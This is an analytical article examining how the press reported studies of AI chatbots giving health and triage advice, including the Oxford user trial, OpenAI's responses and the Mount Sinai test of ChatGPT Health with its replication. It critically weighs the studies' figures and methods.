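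Some editors improved on the agency copy with their headlines. The Global Filipino Magazine's *People using AI for symptom checks often get the diagnosis wrong* used quotations from the Reuters report, and its headline was unusually precise in attributing the wrong diagnoses to the people using AI. In South Africa, TechCentral's *Dr Google, meet Dr Chatbot* (2026) ran the agency's text under a headline that continued "neither is ready to see you now". Few other headlines indicated that the control group, which relied on its usual sources, had also done badly, getting each of the two questions wrong more than half the time.

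Outlets that rewrote AFP's report could also add mistakes. Turkey's Daily Sabah gave it a more accurate headline, *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, but its first sentence changed AFP's "more traditional methods" to "traditional, human-reviewed sources". Most of the control group used search engines, and nobody medically reviews everything a search engine finds.

In Germany, too, journalists used expert comments gathered for them by the Science Media Center, which had asked Schmid to assess the study. According to *Health advice from a chatbot?*, published by bidt, the research institute where she is a director, her comments appeared in the tabloid Bild, the Berliner Zeitung and two medical publications, among others. She said that specialised, quality-checked chatbots could be useful for deciding whether to see a doctor. This was a more hopeful view from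 an outside expert than most English-language reports offered.

### Testing the headlines against the results

"No better than other methods" is accurate about what people decided to do, but it leaves out that chatbot users did worse at naming the condition. Oxford's own statements also left this out, as did Rosenbluth when she reported that chatbots were no better than Google at guiding people to the correct diagnosis.

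"Worse than search" fits the trial's diagnosis results but not its results on decisions about care. Computerworld's *AI chatbots are worse than search engines for medical advice* (2026) applied the phrase to both in its headline, but the article correctly reported that chatbots were no better for judging urgency and worse for identifying the condition. That was among the best summaries of the trial in the February coverage. The researchers were less careful on their own website, where they wrote that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment", although no group in the trial had to rely on judgement alone.

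The BBC put Payne's word "dangerous" in quotation marks but followed it with "study finds". Neil Pakenham-Walsh (2026), who coordinates Healthcare Information For All, an international forum on health information, looked up the paper. He wrote that it contained neither "danger" nor "dangerous" and that the findings were "a little more nuanced" than the BBC had reported. He quoted the paper's summary, which said chatbot users were no better than the control group at assessing urgency and "worse at identifying relevant conditions". He also emailed Mahdi for comment.

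Payne still had grounds for her warning, because GPT-4o told a participant to lie down in a dark room, advice that could kill someone with signs of a brain haemorrhage. But the published results don't support the headline, because they don't show that chatbots put people in more danger than their usual sources do. Equal scores on the course of action don't settle the question, since some mistakes are worse than others. Sending a person with a cold to hospital wastes time, but keeping a person with a haemorrhage at home may be fatal. Chatbot users were in more danger if they made more mistakes of the second kind. TechCrunch's 2025 report that chatbots made people more likely to underestimate severity suggests that they did, but none of the six reports in the table followed this up or gave a figure.

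The New York Times's phrase "frequently wrong" is more accurate than it might seem. Even when given the complete vignette, the models chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time. In conversations with participants, they failed to mention any relevant condition in roughly three cases out of ten. These figures don't show whether a reader would do better to search the web.

AAP went further than any of these. Dudley-Nicholson wrote that chatbots "can provide deadly medical advice", which fairly describes the reply about the headache. But she also wrote that two men had asked an AI tool "about a brain bleed", which makes the chatbot's failure sound much stranger than it was. The participants had described a headache, and the task was to work out that it might be a bleed. Like Johnston in 2025, she gave the chatbot users' scores but not the control group's.

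### Whose answers were wrong

The most persistent error, made by several writers, was to treat 34.5% as the chatbot's own score. The figure is a score for people's final answers after talking to a chatbot. In *AI medical chatbots*, a BMJ column, Salisbury (2026) wrote that when chatbots have to deal with real people "they arrive at the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases". The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* described the chatbots as "correctly diagnosing 34% of the time".

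The chatbots named a relevant condition about twice as often as those sentences suggest. Salisbury's broader comparison, to drugs that work in a test tube but fail in the human body, still holds, because the trial did find a failure of that sort. If chatbots had reached the right diagnosis only a third of the time, they would mainly need to get better at diagnosing. But they often mentioned it and people then gave a different answer, so the chatbots also need to make clear which possibility matters most.

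Science News instead put the fault on the users, saying in its subheading that chatbots did worse than Google "because of how volunteers prompted them". Oxford's release listed three problems: people didn't know what to tell the chatbot, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the chatbots mixed good information with bad. Only the first is about prompting. StatsChat, a New Zealand statistics blog, included both possible sources of the problem in the title of its post about the Times and 404 Media stories, *Medical chatbots* (2026), which continued "the questions or the answers".

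Mistakes about the control group mattered less, except for the BBC's. AFP, The Decoder and the AAFP all described the group simply as people using search engines or Google. Oxford's own subheading had encouraged this simplification, and it doesn't change the result much because most of the group did search. But participants could also go straight to the NHS website or rely on what they already knew, and the 47% figure includes those who did.

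## The objection that the models were out of date, and the authors' reply

OpenAI responded to the study on 9 February 2026, the day it came out. A spokesperson told Rosenbluth, for her New York Times article, that the models now behind ChatGPT were significantly better at answering health questions than the one in the study, which the company had since phased out. The spokesperson cited internal data showing that many newer models were far less likely to make common mistakes, including hallucinations (made-up statements) and errors in potentially urgent situations. Current models were also roughly six times more likely than the earlier one to ask a follow-up question.

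The reply, as The Star reprinted it, did not dispute the study's results and covered only one of the three models. Meta did not respond to the newspaper, and the article has no comment from Cohere. People did poorly with all three chatbots, not just GPT-4o.

In March, OpenAI made the same point about the model's age to NPR, the American public radio network. OPB published NPR's report as *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). In the report, Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, encouraged patients to use these tools.

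OpenAI is right about the dates, since the researchers ran the experiment in late 2024. But the models' age matters only if newer models are better at avoiding what went wrong in the conversations.

### The figures behind OpenAI's answer

All of the spokesperson's evidence was company data. The closest published match for the claims about errors is OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's testing. Its health section refers to "errors in potentially urgent situations", almost exactly the spokesperson's phrase, though the connection between the two is inferred.

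OpenAI took the figures from HealthBench, its own health test, using examples that at least two physicians had validated. In the table, gpt-5-main is the model that answers without extended reasoning, as GPT-4o did, and gpt-5-thinking works through a problem first. OpenAI charted these error rates:

| Type of error | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies in difficult health conversations | 15.8% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
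| Failing to inform the user properly in a possibly urgent situation | 20.6% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Failing to allow for local diseases, practices or access to care | 13.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% |

Even gpt-5-main made only about one eleventh as many errors in potentially urgent situations as GPT-4o, which mishandled one in five of them by OpenAI's own measure. Given that rate, GPT-4o's advice to someone with a stiff neck and a terrible headache to rest in a dark room seems less likely to have been a fluke.

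OpenAI published a second set of results, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), four months after the Oxford paper. The company asked physicians to write replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to ChatGPT's free users, above the physicians' replies. They also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed.

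That is better evidence than an exam score, and it bears directly on the weakness the Oxford team found. But doctors rated the replies. When a reply lists three possible conditions, a doctor can tell which one to worry about, and the Oxford participants often could not. A reply can therefore get a high rating from a doctor and still leave a patient with the wrong idea.

The figure of six times as many follow-up questions appears in neither the health section of the system card nor the June post, and it is hard to interpret without a starting rate. It could mean an increase from 2% of health conversations to 12%, with most people still getting an answer without being asked anything, or from 15% to 90%. The ratio also doesn't show whether the questions were good or whether they came before or after the advice.

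### Mahdi's reply

Mahdi answered that the chatbots of late 2024 were already so accurate that it would be difficult to improve their medical knowledge. "The problem was interaction with people," he told Science News.

The study's figures support him on naming the condition. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. At best, about half of the correct suggestions made it into the final answer. If a newer model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation and people used its suggestions at the same rate, they would be right about 50% of the time, only slightly more often than the control group, which was right 47% of the time without an assigned chatbot.

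His reply is weaker on the decision about where to seek care. The models chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time even when given the complete vignette, so misunderstandings with patients can't explain those errors. A model with better judgement could directly reduce them, and OpenAI reports its largest improvement in this area. Advice to call an ambulance is also easier to act on than a list of possible illnesses. A newer chatbot might therefore make people safer even if it did little for their diagnoses.

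### Payne's reply and the studies behind it

Payne addressed the objection in an article for The Conversation on 31 March 2026, which Gavi republished. She wrote that people commonly respond to such studies by pointing out that AI moves faster than academic publishing. She replied that research on triage with more recent models points to the same failings.

Gavi's version doesn't name those studies. Two that were available by then fit her description, though she may have meant others. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, which found that it may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes, ten times each, asking whether each case needed emergency care, non-emergency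 care or self-care. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and the researchers saw no overall improvement with newer models.

The preprint poses a problem for OpenAI's argument, because it compared many generations of the company's models on the same cases. It is also hard to reconcile with the system card, in which o1, the larger version of the preprint's best model, made urgent errors 18.5% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4o. The two tests apparently score different things. The system card's test counts failures to warn people, while the preprint's also marks a model down for sending people to a doctor when they could stay at home. The preprint's researchers gained four percentage points by running a case several times and taking the least urgent answer, which suggests that the models' more common fault was too much caution. The newest model named in the preprint's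 abstract, o4-mini, came out in April 2025, so OpenAI could say that this study is out of date too.

Researchers supplied the cases in both tests, and no patients or members of the public talked to a chatbot. The tests therefore measured how well the models judged urgency, but not whether people still leave out important facts or overlook good advice, which is the problem the Oxford authors stress most. Eleven days earlier, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) had written in *AI in primary care*, an article for British GPs, that tools for the public "must be evaluated with real users". By that standard, Payne's newer studies support only part of her claim.

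Tests on written cases are still useful, though poor scores are stronger evidence than good ones. If a model gets a case wrong with all the facts in front of it, a patient who supplies those facts perfectly will still get bad advice. Good scores are less informative because the Oxford models also did well at naming conditions until people began using them. Later tests have produced some evidence for both sides. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best but still rated some cases as less urgent than they were.

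### Whether more questions would help

If missing information was a large part of the problem, a chatbot that asks for it could do much better without knowing more medicine. The two most-quoted failures in the Oxford transcripts, the headache and gallstone cases, look fixable this way.

Hua and colleagues, in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, write that most benchmarks start from a finished case. This skips the step where a doctor takes a history to turn a patient's vague complaint into a case, which they call the "preformulation gap". A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can do that step. Their own test checks whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, adjusts its advice on urgency when facts are missing, and leaves a summary that a clinician could take over.

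OpenAI's count of follow-up questions covers only a small part of that list. In *CARE-Bench*, a separate paper on triage, Hua and colleagues argue that the best response to a vague symptom may be a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning. They say a long answer that combines self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions leaves the reader to work out what to do now. A model could ask far more questions than GPT-4o just by adding one to the end of every such answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations*, from October 2025, argues for chatbots that seek context from users, so OpenAI is not alone in thinking the approach promising.

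Questions from the chatbot would do less for participants who were told the right condition but wrote down a different one. They would help these participants only if the chatbot used the answers to shorten its list of possible conditions and then said plainly which was most likely or most dangerous.

Repeating the experiment with a current model is the obvious way to settle the matter, but as far as is known, nobody had published a repeat by early December 2026. According to Science News, Mahdi planned follow-up studies of conversations with AI over time and in other languages. Some doctors have applied the old result to new products. The AAFP commentary of 30 March, for example, drew lessons from it for ChatGPT Health. The Oxford team never tested that product, so their result is a reason to ask for evidence about it but can't replace that evidence.

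A repeat of the study would also soon be out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, then replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with versions of GPT-5.6 in August. The Oxford paper took more than a year to get from experiment to journal. At that pace, any trial of ChatGPT will describe a model that its users no longer have, and OpenAI will be able to object each time that the model tested was out of date.

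In its statement on the study, the Oxford Internet Institute compared the testing it wants with clinical trials of new medicines. The institute is right that chatbots need to be tested on people, but ChatGPT, unlike a tablet, keeps changing after a trial. Quicker and more frequent tests would suit chatbots better, perhaps using a standing panel of volunteers who try each new model. OpenAI is well placed to run such a panel because it has its models before anyone else.

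### Invented illnesses

Ethan Goh objected that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario, a concern that applies regardless of the models' age. The New York Times printed no response from the researchers, but the trial's design partly addresses it. The control group was also role-playing, so if pretending to be ill made everyone a little careless, it would lower both groups' scores and leave the comparison between them roughly intact. Using invented patients also let the doctors agree on correct answers in advance, and it would have been unethical to withhold care from someone with a real brain haemorrhage to test whether GPT-4o would spot it.

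Acting as a patient could still have hurt the results of chatbot users more than those of people who searched the web. Someone who searches finds pages that list symptoms and can compare them with the vignette. A chatbot has only what the person types, and a volunteer with nothing at stake may type two lines and stop. Real patients would often have more information to give and more reason to keep asking.

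The objection becomes more serious with newer models. When a chatbot asks whether the pain spreads to the shoulder, a real patient can answer, but a participant has only the vignette. If the doctors who wrote it didn't mention the shoulder, the participant has to guess or say they don't know. This mattered little in late 2024 because the chatbots asked so few questions. Repeating the trial with a model that asks many would require fuller vignettes, or participants with real symptoms that are not dangerous.

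Acting may also help explain why, as Payne and colleagues wrote in March, people in both groups tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were. Access to a chatbot did not reliably correct this, they wrote. TechCrunch went further in its account of the preprint, reporting that the chatbots made people more likely to underestimate. Reading about a crippling headache is very different from having one, and real patients might well seek help sooner, whichever source they used. The trial's scores are therefore a poor guide to how many people at home would ignore an emergency, but a better one to whether a chatbot improved on a search engine for people in the same position.

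### Whose job it is to ask

The New York Times's estimate that users caused about half of the mistakes could be used to defend the chatbots, since a doctor couldn't diagnose gallstones from an incomplete description either. Mahdi's account partly supports this defence. He told Science News that people tend to give information a little at a time, and that they sometimes ignored a chatbot's correct diagnosis.

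Bean didn't accept that responsibility shifted to users when they left out symptoms, because he thought the chatbot should ask about them. OpenAI seems to agree, since it presents the rise in follow-up questions as an improvement.

In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026), Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, also locates the problem in the conversation. But he expects more of the public, arguing that people need to be taught how to use commercial AI tools. Some of this would be easy to teach, such as saying when a symptom began, where it is, how bad it is and what else has changed. Those details would help as much with a GP's receptionist as with a chatbot.

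Teaching users has a limit, though. The participant with the "terrible headache" would have needed to know that a sudden start was important in order to mention it, and people who know that much medicine need the chatbot less. A change to ChatGPT also reaches all its users at once, including those who would never attend a class or read a leaflet. Scott Lucas of ECRI told Science News that both the models and their users may eventually become sophisticated enough to close the gap between them.

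### Secretaries and physicians

Payne concluded that chatbots should be used for different work. In her March article she wrote that today's chatbots "function more like secretaries than physicians". She described them as good at organising information and summarising text, for example when drafting clinical notes, summarising patient records and writing referral letters. She did not think they should be "the front door to healthcare", which some policymakers hope they will become.

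In their article for GPs, Payne and colleagues argued that an LLM adds to human expertise when it structures and summarises information that somebody already has. They said the difficulties between people and AI show up more when the LLM has to produce a new clinical interpretation and the stakes are high. They were cautious even about the secretarial role, warning that new technology often adds to the strain on an overstretched health service in the short term. They did not expect AI to make up for a shortage of staff.

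The Oxford trial did not test whether chatbots make good secretaries, because nobody in it used one to write a letter or summarise a record. Payne's preference makes sense for another reason: a GP who reads a draft referral letter knows the patient and can correct it. A person using a chatbot alone has nobody to correct its mistakes. Some of the uses OpenAI suggests for ChatGPT Health fall between the two. A patient who has it summarise blood tests before an appointment may misread the summary, but will soon see someone who can correct the mistake.

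Payne also doubted that chatbots could take over the consultation. She described the Calgary–Cambridge model, which medical schools have used for decades to teach consultations. In this model, the doctor builds rapport, gathers information through careful questions, finds out what worries the patient, explains the findings and agrees a plan. She wrote that all of this relies on human connection and on judgement "shaped by context and trust".

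Payne may be right about rapport and trust. She is less clearly right about gathering information, because OpenAI says its newer models are better at that part of the consultation, and a trial could test whether they are good enough. She allowed for that possibility, writing that medicine requires people rather than bots "for now, at least".

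## The test of ChatGPT Health on emergencies, and the dispute over its method

Nature Medicine published the first independent test of ChatGPT Health on 23 February 2026, two weeks after the Oxford paper. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, typed invented cases into the product and recorded how soon it told the patient to get care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a figure that comes from only two illnesses. Most of the coverage led with that figure.

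### How the team ran the test

Five researchers ran the main tests from 9 to 11 January, starting two days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. They used the ordinary website and started a new conversation for each prompt. They recorded the underlying model as GPT-5 mini with thinking switched on, according to the supplement Ramaswamy and colleagues published with the paper.

They wrote 30 scenarios across 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as heart rate, oxygen level and blood tests. The team then produced 16 variants of each vignette by changing four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance or transport made it hard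 to get care. This gave 960 responses in total.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring the problem at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. The prompt limited it to the information in the message and required a short explanation, one letter and a confidence score. It had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

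Three physicians set the correct answers, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They worked separately and agreed closely, scoring 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Mount Sinai called them "three independent physicians", but all three were authors of the paper, and one of them, Ashwin Ramaswamy, led it. They settled on a single correct letter for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring letters for the rest, which were borderline cases.

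### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The headline percentages come only from the vignettes with a single correct letter:

| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Right | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency room now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

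The emergency row has four vignettes, two versions each of an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of the 64 responses. It made this error in 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 diabetes responses. In all 33 cases it chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

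The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient could blow out air at only about 60% of their usual best, and the carbon dioxide in their blood was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring. Some of ChatGPT Health's explanations described the raised level as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then cited the patient "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send that patient to the emergency room.

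In the diabetes case, ChatGPT Health gave wrong advice only when it had the blood results. It identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis but treated the patient's normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. With symptoms alone, it sent the patient to the emergency room all 16 times. Across the whole test, measurements improved accuracy from 55% to 78%, mostly because ChatGPT Health sent fewer people with minor complaints to a doctor. In the emergencies, measurements slightly increased the errors, but the difference could be due to chance. Five wrong answers about one patient are weak evidence that measurements worsen its advice in emergencies, though such a pattern would be awkward for a product that invites people to connect their medical records.

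After one of the journal's reviewers pointed out how few emergencies there were, the team tested four textbook ones on 27 January: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health answered all 128 prompts correctly. Across these four and the first two illnesses, it under-triaged 33 of 192 emergency responses, or 17%. That isn't a real-life rate either, because it depends on which illnesses the researchers chose.

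The definition of an emergency was also narrow, because the 52% covers only cases in which the physicians would accept nothing less than the emergency room. They accepted either C or D for suspected appendicitis and for bleeding in the upper gut, so neither answer could add to the 52% in those cases.

Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told NPR, in the report OPB carried, that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right and struggled where there was an "element of time". Asthma and ketoacidosis both fit that description, since a patient who can still talk and drink may be much worse by evening. These two illnesses show that the weakness exists, but not how many other illnesses it affects.

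The 65% over-triage rate is also based on few cases, four scenarios in eight vignettes. It counts any advice to see a doctor, not only advice to go to the emergency room. Most of the over-triage occurred in cases without measurements, where ChatGPT Health was too cautious 95% of the time, compared with 34% when it had them. In one scenario, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, which the physicians attributed to haemorrhoids and thought safe to watch at home. ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care in 31 of 32 responses, though many patients would want a doctor to check such bleeding anyway.

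The confidence scores would not have helped a user spot any of these mistakes. They averaged 79% when the answer was right and 76% when it was wrong.

### When friends say it is nothing

The researchers expected that a reassuring remark from friends or family might sway ChatGPT Health's answers, an effect psychologists call anchoring. They counted how often its answer differed from the one it gave to the plain version of the same case. In borderline cases, this happened in 8 of 240 responses (about 3%) without the remark and 32 of 240 (about 13%) with it.

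The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with an interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of a changed answer were 8 to 232 without the remark and 32 to 208 with it, a ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because the researchers used a statistical model that compares responses within the same case, and some cases were much easier to shift than others. The remark very probably had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain because so few answers changed.

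Of the 40 changes between responses with and without the remark, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care. If the model had simply been following the friend's remark, more of the changes should have been toward less urgent care. Nearly all the changes were between two letters the physicians considered acceptable, and only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lower one. In the clear cases that needed prompt care, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112 responses) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be chance.

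Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) therefore went too far in calling ChatGPT Health "easily persuaded by friends and family members".

The patient's race and gender made no statistically significant difference. The researchers cautioned that this does not show that ChatGPT Health is fair, because there were too few errors to rule out a meaningful gap in how urgently it treated Black patients.

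### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner below a reply, with a link to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. In the main test, one patient with suicidal thoughts got the banner in all 16 variants when the message contained only symptoms and history. The banner never appeared when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether someone with suicidal thoughts needs a crisis line.

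A reviewer thought this might be the most serious failure in the study and asked for more cases. The team tested seven suicidal patients, each with and without measurements, making 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for at least one variant in 4 of the 14, and in 41 of 224 responses. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so an unreliable banner could affect many people.

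Nadkarni said in Mount Sinai's statement that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", meaning they appeared more reliably for people at lower risk. The counts support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a suicide method in mind and 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, but all 23 came from one of the three scenarios of the second kind. The authors told the reviewers that they saw "no systematic relationship" between the banner and how severe the case was. Their word in the abstract, "unpredictable", describes the results better.

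The banner is also separate from the written advice, so a missing banner doesn't show that the model overlooked what the patient wrote. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, nonetheless reported that the tool "frequently fails to detect suicidal ideation". In the two psychiatric scenarios with a single correct answer, one of which involved suicidal thoughts, 1 of ChatGPT Health's 64 responses under-triaged the patient.

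### The coverage and OpenAI's response

The trade press mostly followed Mount Sinai's statement. The statement and the articles in Medical Economics and Digital Health Insights all gave the total of 960 interactions, but not the number of emergency cases behind the 52% figure. This makes the figure look much more reliable than it is. Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026), a repost of the NBC News story, quoted Ramaswamy as saying that the 16 variants of each case should "produce the exact same result". The variants check whether irrelevant details change the answer, so 16 variants of an asthma attack are evidence about only one emergency case.

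Mount Sinai also said that ChatGPT Health had about 40 million daily users, but that is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT as a whole. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* described them as 40 million American adults. Healthcare Brew (2026) also mentioned the Oxford study, without naming it, and wrote that LLMs had "triaged users incorrectly the majority of the time". In the Oxford trial, people using the models got triage wrong most of the time, but the models alone did not.

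An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health or how the company designed it to work. The spokesperson told reporters that the product is for conversations in which the patient answers follow-up questions, but in the test it had to give a verdict after a single message. The spokesperson also said that few people had access so far and that the company was still improving the model's safety before a wider release.

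The description of the test is accurate, since the prompt did not allow ChatGPT Health to ask questions. But OpenAI gave no figures for how ChatGPT Health handles the same asthma patient when it can ask questions. Some users will also act on the first reply, especially if it sounds reassuring.

### What the reviewers had already asked

Nature Medicine's reviewers had raised OpenAI's objection before publication. One found the prompts unlike anything a real patient would write, and suggested letting the model answer freely and categorizing the replies afterwards. Another doubted that emergencies were a main use of the product, since people in real danger are more likely to call an ambulance. The editors asked for data on how people used ChatGPT Health, which the authors did not have.

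The authors conceded that they had tried no other wording of the prompt, and acknowledged in the paper that making the model answer with a letter leaves out the hedged advice an open conversation might produce. They also agreed to call the study a stress test, and replaced a title about "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" with one that named only ChatGPT Health. In the second round, a reviewer wrote that the model seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested, and that the team had not really stress-tested it 960 times if the variants hardly changed the answers. The authors replied "We agree" to the second point. They added a sentence saying that nobody had tested whether the failure extended to other acute illnesses.

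They said the lettered choice makes answers easy to count without interpretation. Their main argument was that the vignettes were a best case. Real patients leave things out and contradict themselves, so if ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies when given complete, consistent information, they reasoned, it is unlikely to do better with what real patients tell it.

The Oxford transcripts partly support this, because participants did leave out important facts. But a patient can supply a missing fact when asked the right question, and the test did not allow that. The authors' own results also don't fit the argument very well. ChatGPT Health gave the right answer every time to the diabetes patient who sent less information, but not to the one who sent a full set of blood results. More complete information helped ChatGPT Health in most of the test, but not reliably in the emergencies the argument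 is about.

### The replications

The Mount Sinai team released all its prompts and responses, which let a group at Macquarie University in Sydney rerun the test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, the group (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the exam-style prompt contributed to the 52% figure. They ran two studies with current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had opposite results on whether natural conversation helps.

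The first used 17 scenarios that LLMs had written under a physician's direction. Five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) chose the right level of care 64% of the time under the exam-style rules and 70% when they got an ordinary patient's message and could answer freely. The researchers gave each model one asthma case 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency room 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three sent the patient there every time. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

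These cases differed from Mount Sinai's, however. The diabetes patient in the new set had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, which makes the emergency much easier to recognise. For the second study, the researchers therefore gave the 60 original vignettes to six models in four formats. They used the plain variant, which had no reassuring friend or obstacle to care. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the facts and urgency of the originals.

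| Format | Right answer, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's prompt, unchanged | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter only | 84% | 21% |

This time free answers did slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies. The under-triage rate for a patient's message and a free answer was 50%, almost the same as Mount Sinai's headline figure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues read the replies and concluded that this was largely due to the scoring. The models typically told the diabetes patient with no blood results that this looked like ketoacidosis, that they should check their glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that they should go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two LLM judges had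 to convert such replies into a letter, and often chose C. The scale has no step between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so no letter matches advice to be seen today.

About 60% of the free-text answers made the decision to go to hospital depend on information the model didn't yet have, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. This supports OpenAI's point about conversations. It also shows a limitation of the Macquarie researchers' own free-text test, which, as they acknowledge, stopped after the first turn.

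The researchers also concede that they could not test ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia. In the title of the first version of their paper, from March, they attributed the failures to format and "not model capability". They have since narrowed that claim and withdrawn the suggestion that natural conversation fixes the triage failures. They also acknowledge that, because each format produced new replies, they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

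The researchers also warn against comparing their 17% with Mount Sinai's 52%, since Mount Sinai's figure pools 16 variants of each vignette and their own test used only one. On that variant, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes. Even that result overstates its performance, because in the asthma case without measurements it sent the patient to the emergency room in only one of the 16 variants, the one the replication happened to use.

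The replication's most useful evidence about ChatGPT Health comes from the unchanged prompt. Given the asthma patient's measurements, the six models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health had done so in 3 of 16 responses. The lettered choice can't explain that difference, because every model was given it. Without measurements, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in all 16 variants of each emergency, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 for asthma and 9 of 16 for diabetes. The prompt does distort the scores, but ChatGPT Health in January also seems to have been worse at recognising this asthma attack than several other models given the same words. Its smaller underlying model may be the reason, though nobody has tested that.

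The two sides also disagree about the medicine. Ramaswamy thought any doctor would send the asthma patient to the emergency room. The physician who checked answers for the Macquarie team, also one of the paper's authors, thought other advice was defensible too for someone who can speak in full sentences after four uses of an inhaler. This objection is most persuasive for the version without measurements, which accounts for 15 of the 33 errors and where the six models also mostly chose C. The other 18 errors are harder to excuse because the message included the patient's test results.

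The Mount Sinai team does not appear to have published a response to the replication. It has said it will test later versions of ChatGPT Health and extend the work to children, medication safety and languages other than English.

### People without the product, and the product without people

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that both Nature Medicine papers tested how LLMs perform "when patients input their symptoms". Only the Oxford study had people type their own messages, and they used older models. The Mount Sinai researchers pasted finished cases into a current product. Ranji also concluded that LLMs do well with a classic case presentation and may be unsafe with unstructured information, but the asthma errors in the Mount Sinai study occurred with structured vignettes.

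NPR distinguished between people's difficulty in using a chatbot and the chatbot's misjudgement of urgency. A patient using ChatGPT Health at home could run into both problems, or could avoid the second if the chatbot asked a good question. Neither study can show how often either outcome occurs.

The Mount Sinai test also had no control group comparable to Oxford's. Nobody gave the same asthma case to people using a search engine or to nurses on a telephone advice line. The 52% therefore measures disagreement with three physicians and can't show whether someone would be safer seeking advice elsewhere.

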